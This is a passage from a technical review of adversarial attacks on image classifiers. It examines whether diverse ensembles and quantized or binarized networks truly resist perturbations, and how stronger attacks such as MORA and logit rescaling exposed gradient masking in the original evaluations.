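| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Transfer between detectors explains only part of the result. The joint attack succeeded with perturbations too small to see, even though perturbations aimed at the Feinman detector evaded the other two only about a fifth of the time. A designer who had tested only the Feinman perturbations might have overestimated the strength of the combination.

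### Training members to disagree about the wrong classes

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to train ensemble members so that adversarial perturbations would transfer less between them. They reasoned that perturbations transfer because networks trained separately on the same data learn similar features. Their method let all the members agree on the correct class but trained them to disagree about the others. They did not encourage members to make different mistakes, as earlier designers had, because modern networks make few mistakes on their training images and forcing them to make more would lower accuracy.

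To measure this disagreement, they take each member's probabilities, remove the one for the correct class, and scale the remaining list to length 1. These lists become the columns of a matrix A, and the ensemble diversity is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(A^{\top}A).$$

This is the squared volume that the columns span. For two members it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Suppose both members assign a 90% probability to "cat" when shown a picture of a cat. The diversity is 1 if one gives the remaining 10% to "dog" and the other gives it to "deer", and 0 if both give it to "dog".

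Pang and colleagues train all K members together to minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log F^{k}_{y} \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar F) \;-\; \beta \log \mathrm{ED}.$$

Here F^k_y is member k's probability for the correct class y, and H is the entropy of the averaged probabilities F̄, which is higher when they are more spread out. The weights α and β set the strength of the two extra terms. Pang and colleagues proved that without the entropy term, the diversity term has no effect on the optimal predictions. The usual training loss pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1. The diversity term depends only on the proportions among the other classes, so it does not stop their total from shrinking to zero. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes, so the diversity term can affect how that probability is divided among them.

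Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* that this training controls the members' outputs only on unperturbed images. It does not directly limit how those outputs change as the pixels change. Two members can rank different classes second on the original image but the same class second on a slightly altered one. Guo and colleagues later proposed a version that also makes the members' predictions disagree on adversarial examples.

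Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 for their strongest ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues noticed several odd results in the original tests. They thought it unlikely that the ensemble would be more accurate at ε = 0.02 than a leading adversarially trained model, yet the reported figures were 30.4% and 27.8%. The basic iterative method also tended to be a stronger attack than projected gradient descent (PGD), although the two differ only in their starting points. Both attacks used only ten steps of size ε/10.

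The step size may explain why the random start made the attack weaker. Ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel value by at most ε, which is just enough to reach either edge of the budget from the original image. A value that starts halfway towards one edge cannot reach the other.

Tramèr and colleagues used the designers' own code and trained weights, and strengthened the attack in stages:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy at ε = 0.01 |
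|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Boundary-following attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repeats of the boundary-following attack | 0% |

Adding iterations beyond 250 made no difference. Brendel and Bethge's boundary-following attack starts from a heavily perturbed image that the model already misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between correct and incorrect predictions towards the original image. This helped where PGD had stopped making progress. Pang and colleagues had also used many attacks, but three of them were close variants of PGD with the same ten steps, so all three were likely to fail together.

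### Giving each member a different task

Verma and Swami (2019) made the ensemble's members less alike by training each one to answer a different yes-or-no question. They gave each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones with one position per member. Each member learns to predict the digit at its own position in the correct class's codeword. The ensemble predicts the class whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs.

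Ten classes need at least four members, since three bits can distinguish only eight classes. Further members add redundancy, as in the codes that correct errors in data transmission. If any two codewords differ in at least seven positions, three members can give the wrong bit and the correct codeword will still be the closest. A perturbation would have to mislead several members at once, and Verma and Swami hoped that giving the members different tasks would prevent this.

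Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. At the larger budget, an attacker can make every picture the same grey, so a competent attack would have left accuracy at about 10% at most. Verma and Swami took the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that the defence did not rely on gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues objected that accuracy should have fallen to zero.

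The cause was probably in the code that combined the members' scores. It passed each score through a sigmoid function, which maps it to between 0 and 1, then took a logarithm and applied softmax. The attack's cross-entropy loss added another logarithm. Rounding loses information in chains like this. For example, the sigmoid of 20 is about two billionths below 1, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The computed slope is then zero, even though the score can still change.

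Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the logarithm from the version they attacked, and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss. These changes alone brought accuracy below 20% at ε = 0.031. Accuracy fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts per class, and counted a success at any of the 100 steps instead of only the last.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences in their study, which included these two ensembles and EMPIR, the mixed-precision ensemble. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply to the original message.

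### Training members to have different gradients

Other designers tried to control the gradients directly. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) proposed a gradient alignment loss (GAL), which penalises the cosine similarity between the members' gradients. TRS (2021) adds a penalty on sharp changes in the loss, because gradients at right angles on the original image may line up a few steps away, and a smoother loss makes them change more slowly. DVERGE (2020) instead generates adversarial examples for one member and trains the others to classify them correctly.

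The linear calculation in the previous section shows that a joint attack can succeed even when all the gradients are at right angles. Guo and colleagues add that the angles alone do not determine how well a joint attack works. They compared two pairs of linear models with the same cosine between their gradients and the same average loss when each model was attacked separately. A joint attack could raise the squared error to 8 for one pair but only to about 7.2 for the other, because the lengths of the gradients matter as well as their directions. In their experiments on two CIFAR-10 classes, the loss under a joint attack kept falling as the ensemble grew, although the average cosine hardly changed.

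In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) re-evaluated all three defences and the one by Pang and colleagues. They identified two obstacles to an ordinary attack. Averaging the members' probabilities flattens the loss where the members are confident, and members' differing gradients can partly cancel out. Their model-reweighing attack (MORA) adjusts each member's influence at every step.

The weight of a member is the rate at which the ensemble's margin changes as that member's margin changes. For averaged probabilities, it is

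$$\lambda_m = \frac{1}{\tau M}\, s_{\hat y}\,(1 + s_y - s_{\hat y}), \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(z_m/\tau),$$

as long as member m still classifies the image correctly, and zero afterwards. Here z_m is the member's list of logits, y is the correct class, ŷ is the wrong class with the highest score, and M is the number of members. The temperature τ is a constant that makes the probabilities more even when it is large.

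With two classes and τ = 1, this weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the member's probability for the correct class. The ordinary mean-probability loss already weights members this way, but MORA also stops attacking members that already misclassify the input, and it can raise the temperature. Suppose one member gives both classes equal probability, and another's logit for the correct class is 10 higher than its logit for the wrong one. At τ = 1, the first member gets about 5,500 times as much weight as the second, so the second has almost no effect on the attack. At τ = 5, the value Yu and colleagues used for averaged probabilities, the first gets only 2.4 times as much.

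The attack then combines the weighted logits with the output of the whole ensemble. Yu and colleagues tried five mixtures, ranging from the ensemble's output alone to the weighted logits alone, and ran 100 iterations with each. The strongest version of MORA also targets each of the nine wrong classes for 100 iterations, bringing the total to 1,400.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for ensembles that average probabilities. The "original" figures are the designers' own, except for TRS, which Yu and colleagues retrained because no trained weights were available. All attacks in the first four columns use ε = 0.01.

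| Defence and number of members | Original | PGD, 500 iterations | AutoAttack | MORA | MORA at ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, 3 | 29.1% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Pang and colleagues, 8 | 20.2% | 9.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GAL, 3 | 19.5% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GAL, 8 | 56.3% | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 0.2% |
| TRS, 3 | 19.7% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
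| TRS, 8 | 23.6% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE, 3 | 47.4% | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE, 8 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% | 2.3% |

The gap was largest for GAL with eight members. There, 500 iterations of PGD lowered the original figure by only three percentage points, so an evaluator could easily have concluded that the attack had converged. MORA then lowered it by another 26 points. MORA without the weights made faster progress at first on these ensembles, but it also stalled after about ten iterations.

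DVERGE with eight members held up much better at ε = 0.01, where the strongest attack lowered the reported accuracy by only four points. However, that budget is only a third of the standard one for CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.03 the accuracy was 2.3%, whereas the single adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% at a slightly larger budget. Yu and colleagues suggest that DVERGE resisted the attack at the smaller budget because it resembles adversarial training, since its members learn from adversarial examples. Training it takes about five times as much computation as the method of Pang and colleagues.

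Yu and colleagues also changed how the ensembles combined their members' outputs. Under MORA at ε = 0.01, the eight-member ensembles had the following accuracies:

| Defence | Majority vote | Averaged probabilities | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| GAL | 20.2% | 27.4% | 30.7% |
| TRS | 10.7% | 15.6% | 18.2% |
| DVERGE | 46.1% | 55.6% | 60.5% |

Voting was the least robust method for three of the four, which is surprising because an attacker has to fool about half of the members to change a vote. Averaged probabilities sometimes gave the wrong answer when only three of the eight members were wrong, and averaged logits when only two were. Voting may have been less robust because it ignores confidence. A member the attack has pushed barely over the boundary counts as much as one that strongly favours the correct class. With averaged logits,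 the confident member can outweigh several that are barely over the boundary.

Voting also made the ensembles look more robust than they were. An eight-member GAL ensemble that used voting kept 31.4% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 20.2% under MORA. With averaged logits, the accuracies under the two attacks differed by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

### An ensemble inside one network

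Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble from the layers of a single network and called it "ensemble everything everywhere". The network receives several copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise, colour shifts and other random changes. Small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each produce logits for all the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines these logits.

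CrossMax works on a table of logits with one row per layer and one column per class. It subtracts the highest value in each row from that row, then the highest value in each column from that column. For each class, it then outputs one of the highest values in that class's column (the third highest in the released code). This prevents a single layer from dominating the result.

Suppose that one layer gives "cat" and "dog" logits of 5 and 3, a second gives 4 and 3, and an attack makes a third give 0 and 20. Averaging picks dog, because the mean logit is 3 for cat and about 8.7 for dog. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from both of that layer's logits, which leaves 0 and −2, 0 and −1, and −20 and 0. It then subtracts each class's highest value across the layers, which changes nothing here because both are already 0. With only three layers, one would then take the second-highest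 value for each class, which is 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so CrossMax picks cat.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies against AutoAttack of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. As further evidence of robustness, they perturbed a blank image without limit until the model assigned it to a particular class, and the resulting image had recognisable features of that class. Robust models often behave this way, and the result suggested that attacks could follow the model's gradients.

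Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found strong evidence of gradient masking. The loss around an image had many sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they kept the random changes fixed. They also tested whether the original attack could find adversarial examples known to exist. They replaced the model's final layer with one trained so that every image had an adversarial example within the budget, and the attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

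Zhang and colleagues trained the models with the released code, which gave somewhat lower accuracies than the larger models in the original paper. They then computed perturbations on a copy of the model that used a simple mean in place of CrossMax, and tested them on the real one. The copy had the same weights and far more useful gradients. To deal with the randomness, they averaged each gradient over many random draws. These are their results for 100 test images at ε = 8/255:

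| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a similar attack based on Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The accuracy remaining after the attack is low, and on CIFAR-10 it is close to random guessing. Replacing CrossMax when computing perturbations made the biggest difference on CIFAR-10. The resulting perturbations worked better against the complete model than perturbations computed on the complete model itself, whereas they should have failed if CrossMax had provided real robustness. The recognisable features were also poor evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net,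 had similarly interpretable gradients but only modest robustness.

The first version of their evaluation also contained a serious mistake. They ran several attacks in sequence and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the total perturbation could reach ten times the allowed budget. Fort discovered the error, and the team corrected the results. They now save the finished images and check them against the originals with a separate program. They still consider the multi-resolution method useful for visualising what a model has learned and for generating images.

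### Why the original evaluations failed

The evaluations went wrong for different reasons, and a check that exposes one problem can miss another. Running the attack for longer showed that the tests by Pang and colleagues had not converged. The same check would have been misleading for GAL, where PGD settled at 53% because it balanced the members poorly. More iterations would not have helped with error-correcting codes either while rounding errors kept the computed gradient at zero. The suspicious accuracy at ε = 0.5 exposed that problem. For "ensemble everything everywhere", the combination rule and the random noise masked the gradients, so the evaluators had to replace the rule and average over the noise.

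The members of these ensembles often failed on different perturbations, as their designers had generally assumed. This was true of the Feinman detector and its two companions, and DVERGE reduced transfer enough to help at small perturbation budgets. But an attacker can search for perturbations on which the members fail together, and these turned out to be common at ordinary budgets, even for DVERGE, whose members learn from adversarial examples.

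Diversity among models can increase the number of perturbations an attacker needs. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, counted how many different perturbations of an image an attacker needs to fool a given share of a group of models, when each perturbation may fool different models. They compared three groups of MNIST classifiers. The models in the first group differed only in their random starting weights, those in the second also differed in training data and procedure, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. At ε = 0.05, the attacker needed substantially more perturbations for the third group than for either of the others.

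That measure suits models used separately, where an attacker can send a different image to each. The members of an ensemble all receive the same image, so an attacker needs only one perturbation that makes a majority predict the same wrong class, no matter how many more it would take to fool the rest. The count is also only an upper bound, because the joint attack used to find it may miss perturbations that fool more models at once.

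## Are quantized models harder to fool, or only harder to attack by gradients?

Sen and colleagues argued that the members of their quantized ensemble are not only diverse but also individually harder to fool because of their low precision. If so, a joint attack on such an ensemble is harder than one on full-precision members. But if low precision only makes gradients less useful to an attacker, one who finds a better way to choose how to change the input will fool these networks as easily as any others.

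### The case for binarized networks

The most favourable evidence comes from *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017). A binarized network restricts its weights and activations to −1 and +1. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks behaving too linearly, and a binarized network is far from linear. Galloway and colleagues also suspected that binarized networks would be hard to attack for the same reason they are hard to train, since training and attacks both rely on gradients.

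Their early results on MNIST supported this. After 100 iterations of a Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at chosen wrong classes, no full-precision network had more than 2% accuracy, while the largest binarized network had 22%. The gap was even wider under the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. Two further tests changed the picture, however. One added a small learned scaling factor to the hidden layers of a binarized network. The other attacked each network with perturbations computed on a substitute, a small ordinary network trained to imitate the target's answers. These are the accuracies for the largest networks:

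| Network | Fast gradient sign method on the network itself | Same method on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binarized | 78% | 39% |
| Binarized, with scaling factor | 16% | 54% |

The scaling factor removed the whole advantage under the direct attack, even though the network was still binarized. Without the scaling factor, the network was easier to fool through a substitute model than through its own gradients, which should not happen if those gradients are useful. Galloway and colleagues attributed this to gradient masking. In a smaller network, they found that the logits were about four times as large without the scaling factor, so the softmax probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and the gradient nearly vanished.

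They thought a second obstacle would be harder to remove. They trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs and binarized its middle layer. Its slope had sharp peaks and edges, and it was flat almost everywhere when they doubled the number of hidden units.

### Rounding can erase a perturbation or enlarge it

Quantization also has intuitive appeal as a defence because rounding can remove small changes before they reach the output, but it can enlarge them too. For example, the 2-bit quantizer removes a perturbation that moves an activation from 0.35 to 0.45, because both values round to 1/3. However, 0.48 rounds to 1/3 and 0.52 rounds to 2/3, so a change of 0.04 becomes a change of 0.33.

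If activations were spread evenly over the range, these effects would cancel out on average. A shift of 0.04 would cross a rounding threshold 12% of the time, growing to 0.33 when it did and disappearing otherwise, so the average shift would still be 0.04. Real activations are not spread evenly, so the net effect has to be measured.

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) compared a network's first-layer activations on 128 CIFAR-10 images with those on adversarial versions of the same images, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding brought the two sets closer together when the perturbation size ε was small, but pushed them further apart once ε exceeded about 3/255. Perturbations also grow as they pass through the layers, so one that starts below this threshold can be well above it deeper in the network. The growth was greater with fewer bits.

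Lin and colleagues concluded that ordinary quantization makes networks easier to fool. To fix this, they limited how much each layer can enlarge a perturbation. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. The constants of successive layers multiply, so sixteen layers with a constant of 1.2 could enlarge a perturbation up to 18 times. Lin and colleagues added a penalty to the usual cross-entropy training loss:

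$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \big\|W_l^{\top}W_l - I\big\|^2.$$

Here W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the columns of each W_l have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying by such a matrix leaves distances unchanged.

The table gives their results for a network with quantized activations, attacked with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 8/255. The last column uses β = 0.001.

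| Bits per activation | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Under attack, trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.8% | 39.3% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 51.3% |

With the penalty, the quantized networks did slightly better than the full-precision one, by at most 2.7 percentage points. Most of the improvement over an ordinary network came from the penalty itself, which added almost ten points at full precision.

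The fast gradient sign method is also a weak test. Under ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) at the same budget, a 1-bit network trained with a stronger penalty kept 4% accuracy, and an ordinary network kept 1%. When the PGD perturbations came from a different model, the 1-bit network did worse than the ordinary one, with 50% accuracy against 64%.

### Getting a gradient through a rounding step

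A single layer of rounded activations is enough to block PGD, because their slope is zero almost everywhere. The chain rule gives the gradient for a pixel by multiplying the slopes along each path from that pixel to the loss, then adding the products. If every path passes through a rounded activation, every product is zero, and so is the gradient.

The straight-through estimator replaces that zero with a slope of 1. Lin and colleagues implement it as

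$$y = x + \mathrm{stopgrad}\big[\mathrm{quantize}(x) - x\big].$$

The two copies of x cancel, so y equals the rounded value. The software treats the bracket as a constant when it differentiates, so it computes a slope of 1 for y. For binarized activations, the usual version has a slope of 1 when the input is between −1 and 1, and 0 outside that range.

A slope of 1 is sensible because the rounded value rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, so its average slope is 1. Suppose a 2-bit activation of 0.45 feeds into a logit with a weight of 3. The true slope is zero, but the straight-through estimator gives 3. Raising the activation to 0.46 changes nothing, but raising it to 0.51 crosses the rounding threshold and lifts the logit by 1. For that second change, the estimator predicts a rise of 0.18, which is in the right direction but too small.

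Over several layers, the estimated gradient can also point in the wrong direction. In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) varied one input of a small binarized network and plotted its two class scores, and did the same for a version that replaced the binarization with a continuous function. The scores behaved so differently that the slope of the continuous version gave little information about the real network. An attack that uses the straight-through estimator can therefore miss adversarial examples, though any that the attacker confirms on the real network are genuine.

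### Direct attacks on networks of one to four bits

Bernhard and colleagues found two of the usual signs of gradient masking when they attacked quantized networks directly. On one network, a multi-step attack did no better than a single-step attack, and a gradient-free attack did better than a gradient-based one.

They trained CIFAR-10 networks at several precisions, leaving the first and last layers unquantized. Three of their attacks use gradients: the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and Carlini-Wagner. The other two, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) and zeroth-order optimization (ZOO), estimate a direction from the network's outputs.

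| Attack | 32 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 4 bits | 1-bit weights, 32-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 12% | 66% | 19% | 18% | 11% |
| Basic iterative method | 7% | 66% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3% | 11% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| SPSA | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 56% | 83% | 73% | 0% |

Quantizing only the weights made almost no difference. With 2, 3 or 4 bits for both weights and activations, SPSA reduced accuracy to zero, as it did at full precision. Only the fully binarized network looked robust, and the basic iterative method did no better against it than a single-step attack. But SPSA lowered its accuracy from 66% to 16% within the same limit of about 0.03 per pixel value.

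The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget, and its successful perturbations of the binarized network changed some pixel values by 0.08 on average, so the 11% under this attack is not a robust accuracy at that limit. With no limit, an adversarial example exists for practically every image, so the 11% consists of images on which the search failed. The successful perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.78, against 0.58 at full precision. The binarized network may be slightly harder to fool, or the attack may have found longer perturbations than it needed.

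Both attacks relied on the straight-through estimator, so Carlini-Wagner probably worked better than the basic iterative method because of its loss. Carlini-Wagner compares logits directly, while the basic iterative method uses cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is very confident.

### Why one gradient-free attack failed

ZOO left the 2-bit network with 83% accuracy, only four points below its accuracy without an attack. An evaluator who used ZOO to check for gradient masking would have wrongly concluded that the network was robust.

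The failure occurs because ZOO estimates slopes by raising and lowering one pixel value by a tiny amount. Bernhard and colleagues explain that this usually leaves every activation at the same level, so the estimate is zero. Occasionally it pushes an activation across a threshold, and the estimate is enormous.

The same thing happens with a single 2-bit activation. At an input of 0.40, moving 0.01 either way leaves the rounded value at 1/3, so the estimated slope is 0. At 0.495, the same movement gives 1/3 on one side and 2/3 on the other, so the estimate is about 17. Moving 0.30 either way from 0.40 gives 0 and 2/3, so the estimate is 1.1, close to the average slope of 1.

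SPSA changes all the pixels at once in random directions and combines the results of many trials. Each trial pushes many activations across thresholds, so the jumps partly average out. Bernhard and colleagues credit SPSA's success to this tolerance of noisy functions. SPSA also works on logits, whereas ZOO uses log softmax probabilities. But ZOO succeeded completely when only the weights were quantized, so the rounded activations must be the main cause of its failure.

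Bernhard and colleagues noticed that the few successful ZOO perturbations of the 1-bit and 2-bit networks were very short, averaging 0.10 and 0.13 in ℓ2 norm, compared with 0.72 at full precision. They suggested that ZOO estimates the gradient better than the straight-through estimator where the function is smooth. A simpler explanation is that ZOO fooled only images that were already close to being misclassified. At 4 bits its successful perturbations averaged 1.09, longer than at full precision, which is hard to explain if ZOO's gradient estimate was more accurate.

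### Rescaling the logits of binary networks

Rounded activations cannot explain every case of masking, because networks with binary weights and ordinary activations sometimes resist PGD too. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) tested CIFAR-10 networks of this type, and fully binarized ones, for gradient masking. More PGD iterations did not improve the attack, and perturbations computed on a full-precision network worked better than PGD on the binary network. However, a larger perturbation budget raised the success rate, as it would for a network with useful gradients.

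A single test can therefore miss the problem. In a workshop version of the paper, Gupta and Ajanthan compared PGD with a transfer attack on five binary networks trained in different ways. On two of them, the transfer attack reduced accuracy to 2.2% and 2.9%, while PGD reduced it only to 33.0% and 27.0%, respectively. On a third network, accuracy was 22.5% under PGD and 23.8% under the transfer attack, which looks normal, but an improved version of PGD reduced it to 0.01%.

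The improvement follows from the formula for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss:

$$\nabla_x L = (p - y)^{\top} J.$$

Here p is the list of softmax probabilities, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and the matrix J contains the slopes of the logits with respect to the pixels. When the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, p equals y and the gradient is zero. Binary weights are much larger than typical full-precision weights, so they tend to produce steep slopes and large logits. The singular values of J measure how much the network amplifies small changes to the image. Their mean was 35.3 for one binary network and 8.1 for its full-precision counterpart.

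Gupta and Ajanthan multiply all the logits by a positive number β before the softmax, which leaves the ranking of the classes, and so the prediction, unchanged. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 200. The wrong class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient is zero too. With β = 0.02, the difference shrinks to 4, the wrong class has a probability of 1.8%, and the gradient is usable again. Larger attack steps would not help, because PGD multiplies the step size by the sign of the gradient, which is zero when the gradient is zero.

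One of their two ways of choosing β is to divide 1 by the mean singular value of J, which gives about 0.03 for the network above. If the probability of the correct class is still within ρ = 0.01 of 1, they shrink the logits further by the factor

$$-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{\rho}{(d-1)(1-\rho)},$$

where d is the number of classes and γ is the gap between the highest and lowest logits. With ten classes, this reduces the gap to 6.8. Their other method tries 100 values of β for each image and keeps the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to changes in the image.

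The table shows the effect on one network design, VGG-16, at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Full precision | Binary weights | Binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 91.5% | 89.7% |
| PGD, one random start | 0.0% | 47.3% | 78.0% |
| PGD, 20 random starts | 0.0% | 38.5% | 59.3% |
| Square Attack | 2.3% | 2.0% | 16.7% |
| Auto-PGD with the DLR loss | 0.8% | 8.2% | 0.4% |
| PGD with rescaled logits | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

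The fully binarized network kept 59% accuracy against an attack with 20 restarts, but rescaling the logits reduced its accuracy to 0.01% with one start and 20 steps. Auto-PGD came close to that result because its difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss does not depend on the scale of the logits. This supports the view that the confident softmax was the main obstacle, since the straight-through estimator worked well enough once the attacker corrected for the softmax.

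Bernhard and colleagues found no benefit from binarizing only the weights, but the VGG-16 network with binary weights kept 47% accuracy under PGD. The training method probably accounts for much of the difference. Bernhard and colleagues used BinaryConnect, and in the workshop comparison a BinaryConnect network kept only 4.4% accuracy under PGD. Bernhard's group also left the first and last layers at full precision. Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in ImageNet networks with binary weights that left the same layers at full precision and had extra scaling factors, and ordinary PGD fooled those networks completely.

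### Attacks that need no gradient at all

Khalil and colleagues avoided gradients by treating the attack on a binarized network as an exact optimization problem. Each pixel's perturbation is a continuous variable between −ε and ε, and each hidden neuron gets a variable h that is 1 if the neuron outputs +1 and 0 if it outputs −1. Let a be the neuron's input, and let L < 0 and U > 0 be the lowest and highest values it can take. Two constraints tie h to a:

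$$a \le U h, \qquad a \ge L(1-h).$$

If h is 0, the first constraint keeps a from being positive, and if h is 1, the second keeps it from being negative. A solver then looks for the perturbation that gives a chosen wrong class the largest lead over the original prediction. If the solver finishes and the largest possible lead is negative, no allowed perturbation can make that class overtake the original prediction, which is a guarantee PGD cannot give.

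The solver is far too slow for large networks. On MNIST at ε = 0.01, it averaged 27 seconds per image for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and 777 seconds with 200 neurons per layer. At larger ε, most runs reached the 30-minute time limit. The exact solutions still revealed adversarial examples that an iterated fast gradient sign attack had missed.

A faster method, IProp, solves the problem one layer at a time. It finds which outputs of the last hidden layer would favour the wrong class, then searches for outputs of the previous layer that would produce as many of them as possible, and continues back to the pixels. Producing every favourable output at once would usually require too large a perturbation, so each round targets only a few neurons. IProp keeps the new perturbation if the real network's scores improve. It fooled more images than the iterated gradient attack for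 nearly all the networks and budgets that Khalil and colleagues tested.

Gupta and Ajanthan later compared IProp with their rescaled PGD on a binarized MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. Rescaled PGD changed more predictions at the budgets they tried, so even a heavily quantized network can have useful gradients once the attacker corrects their scale.

### What remains after strong attacks

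Without adversarial training, quantized networks keep little robustness under the strongest of these attacks. In Gupta and Ajanthan's main ℓ∞ comparison on CIFAR-10, rescaled PGD reduced every binary network to 0.5% accuracy or less. An ℓ2 attack left fully binarized networks with up to 9% accuracy, compared with about 1% at full precision. In Bernhard and colleagues' SPSA tests, the highest remaining accuracy was 40%, for a fully binarized network that classifies house numbers. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled that network on all but 6% of images, though it needed larger perturbations than at full precision. Binarization may therefore provide a little real protection, but a better attack could lower these figures.

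Gupta and Ajanthan expected rescaling to work on 2- to 4-bit networks too, but ran all their experiments on binary networks. Bernhard and colleagues used SPSA to attack 2- to 4-bit networks on CIFAR-10, and their results show no extra robustness to explain.

Adversarial training gives quantized networks robustness that survives these attacks. Gupta and Ajanthan trained three binary-weight networks and a full-precision one on PGD examples at ε = 8/255. Under rescaled PGD, the binary networks kept 39% to 42% accuracy, so they were still easier to fool than the full-precision network, which kept 47%. These accuracies were less than two percentage points below those under ordinary PGD, which suggests that the networks had useful gradients before rescaling.

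Some forms of quantization can mask gradients even with adversarial training. Lin and colleagues reproduced an earlier defence by Rakin and colleagues, which squashes activations into a fixed range with a tanh function and then rounds them to 2 bits. Its accuracy was 71.0% under direct PGD, against 50.5% for a full-precision network with the same training. Under perturbations transferred from another model, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the full-precision network kept 65.6%. A transfer attack that does more damage than a direct one is a sign of masking. When Lin and colleagues replaced tanh with simple clipping, the 2-bit network's accuracy was 48.9% under direct PGD and 59.4% under transfer, so it no longer showed that sign or outperformed the full-precision network.

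## Do perturbations carry over between precisions?

Since quantized networks are about as easy to fool as full-precision ones, an ensemble of them must get its protection from the differences between its members. Its designers hope that a perturbation made for one precision will fail at another. Bernhard and colleagues found that this often happens and built a defence on it. Later researchers found perturbations that work at many precisions.

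### Transfer between networks of different precision

Bernhard and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR-10 network at each precision, all with the same architecture. They made adversarial examples on one network, the source, and measured how accurately the others classified them. The table gives the accuracy of networks with quantized weights and activations under the basic iterative method and SPSA. Both attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.03.

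| Source | Attack | 32 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| 32 bits | Basic iterative method | 7% | 64% | 32% | 38% | 26% |
| 32 bits | SPSA | 0% | 64% | 28% | 38% | 23% |
| 2 bits | Basic iterative method | 30% | 68% | 6% | 39% | 20% |
| 2 bits | SPSA | 57% | 72% | 0% | 57% | 39% |
| 1 bit | SPSA | 81% | 16% | 79% | 76% | 79% |

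Every attack did the most damage to the network it was made on. The fully binarized network differed most from the others. SPSA perturbations made on it lowered its own accuracy to 16% but lowered the other networks' accuracy by at most 12 percentage points.

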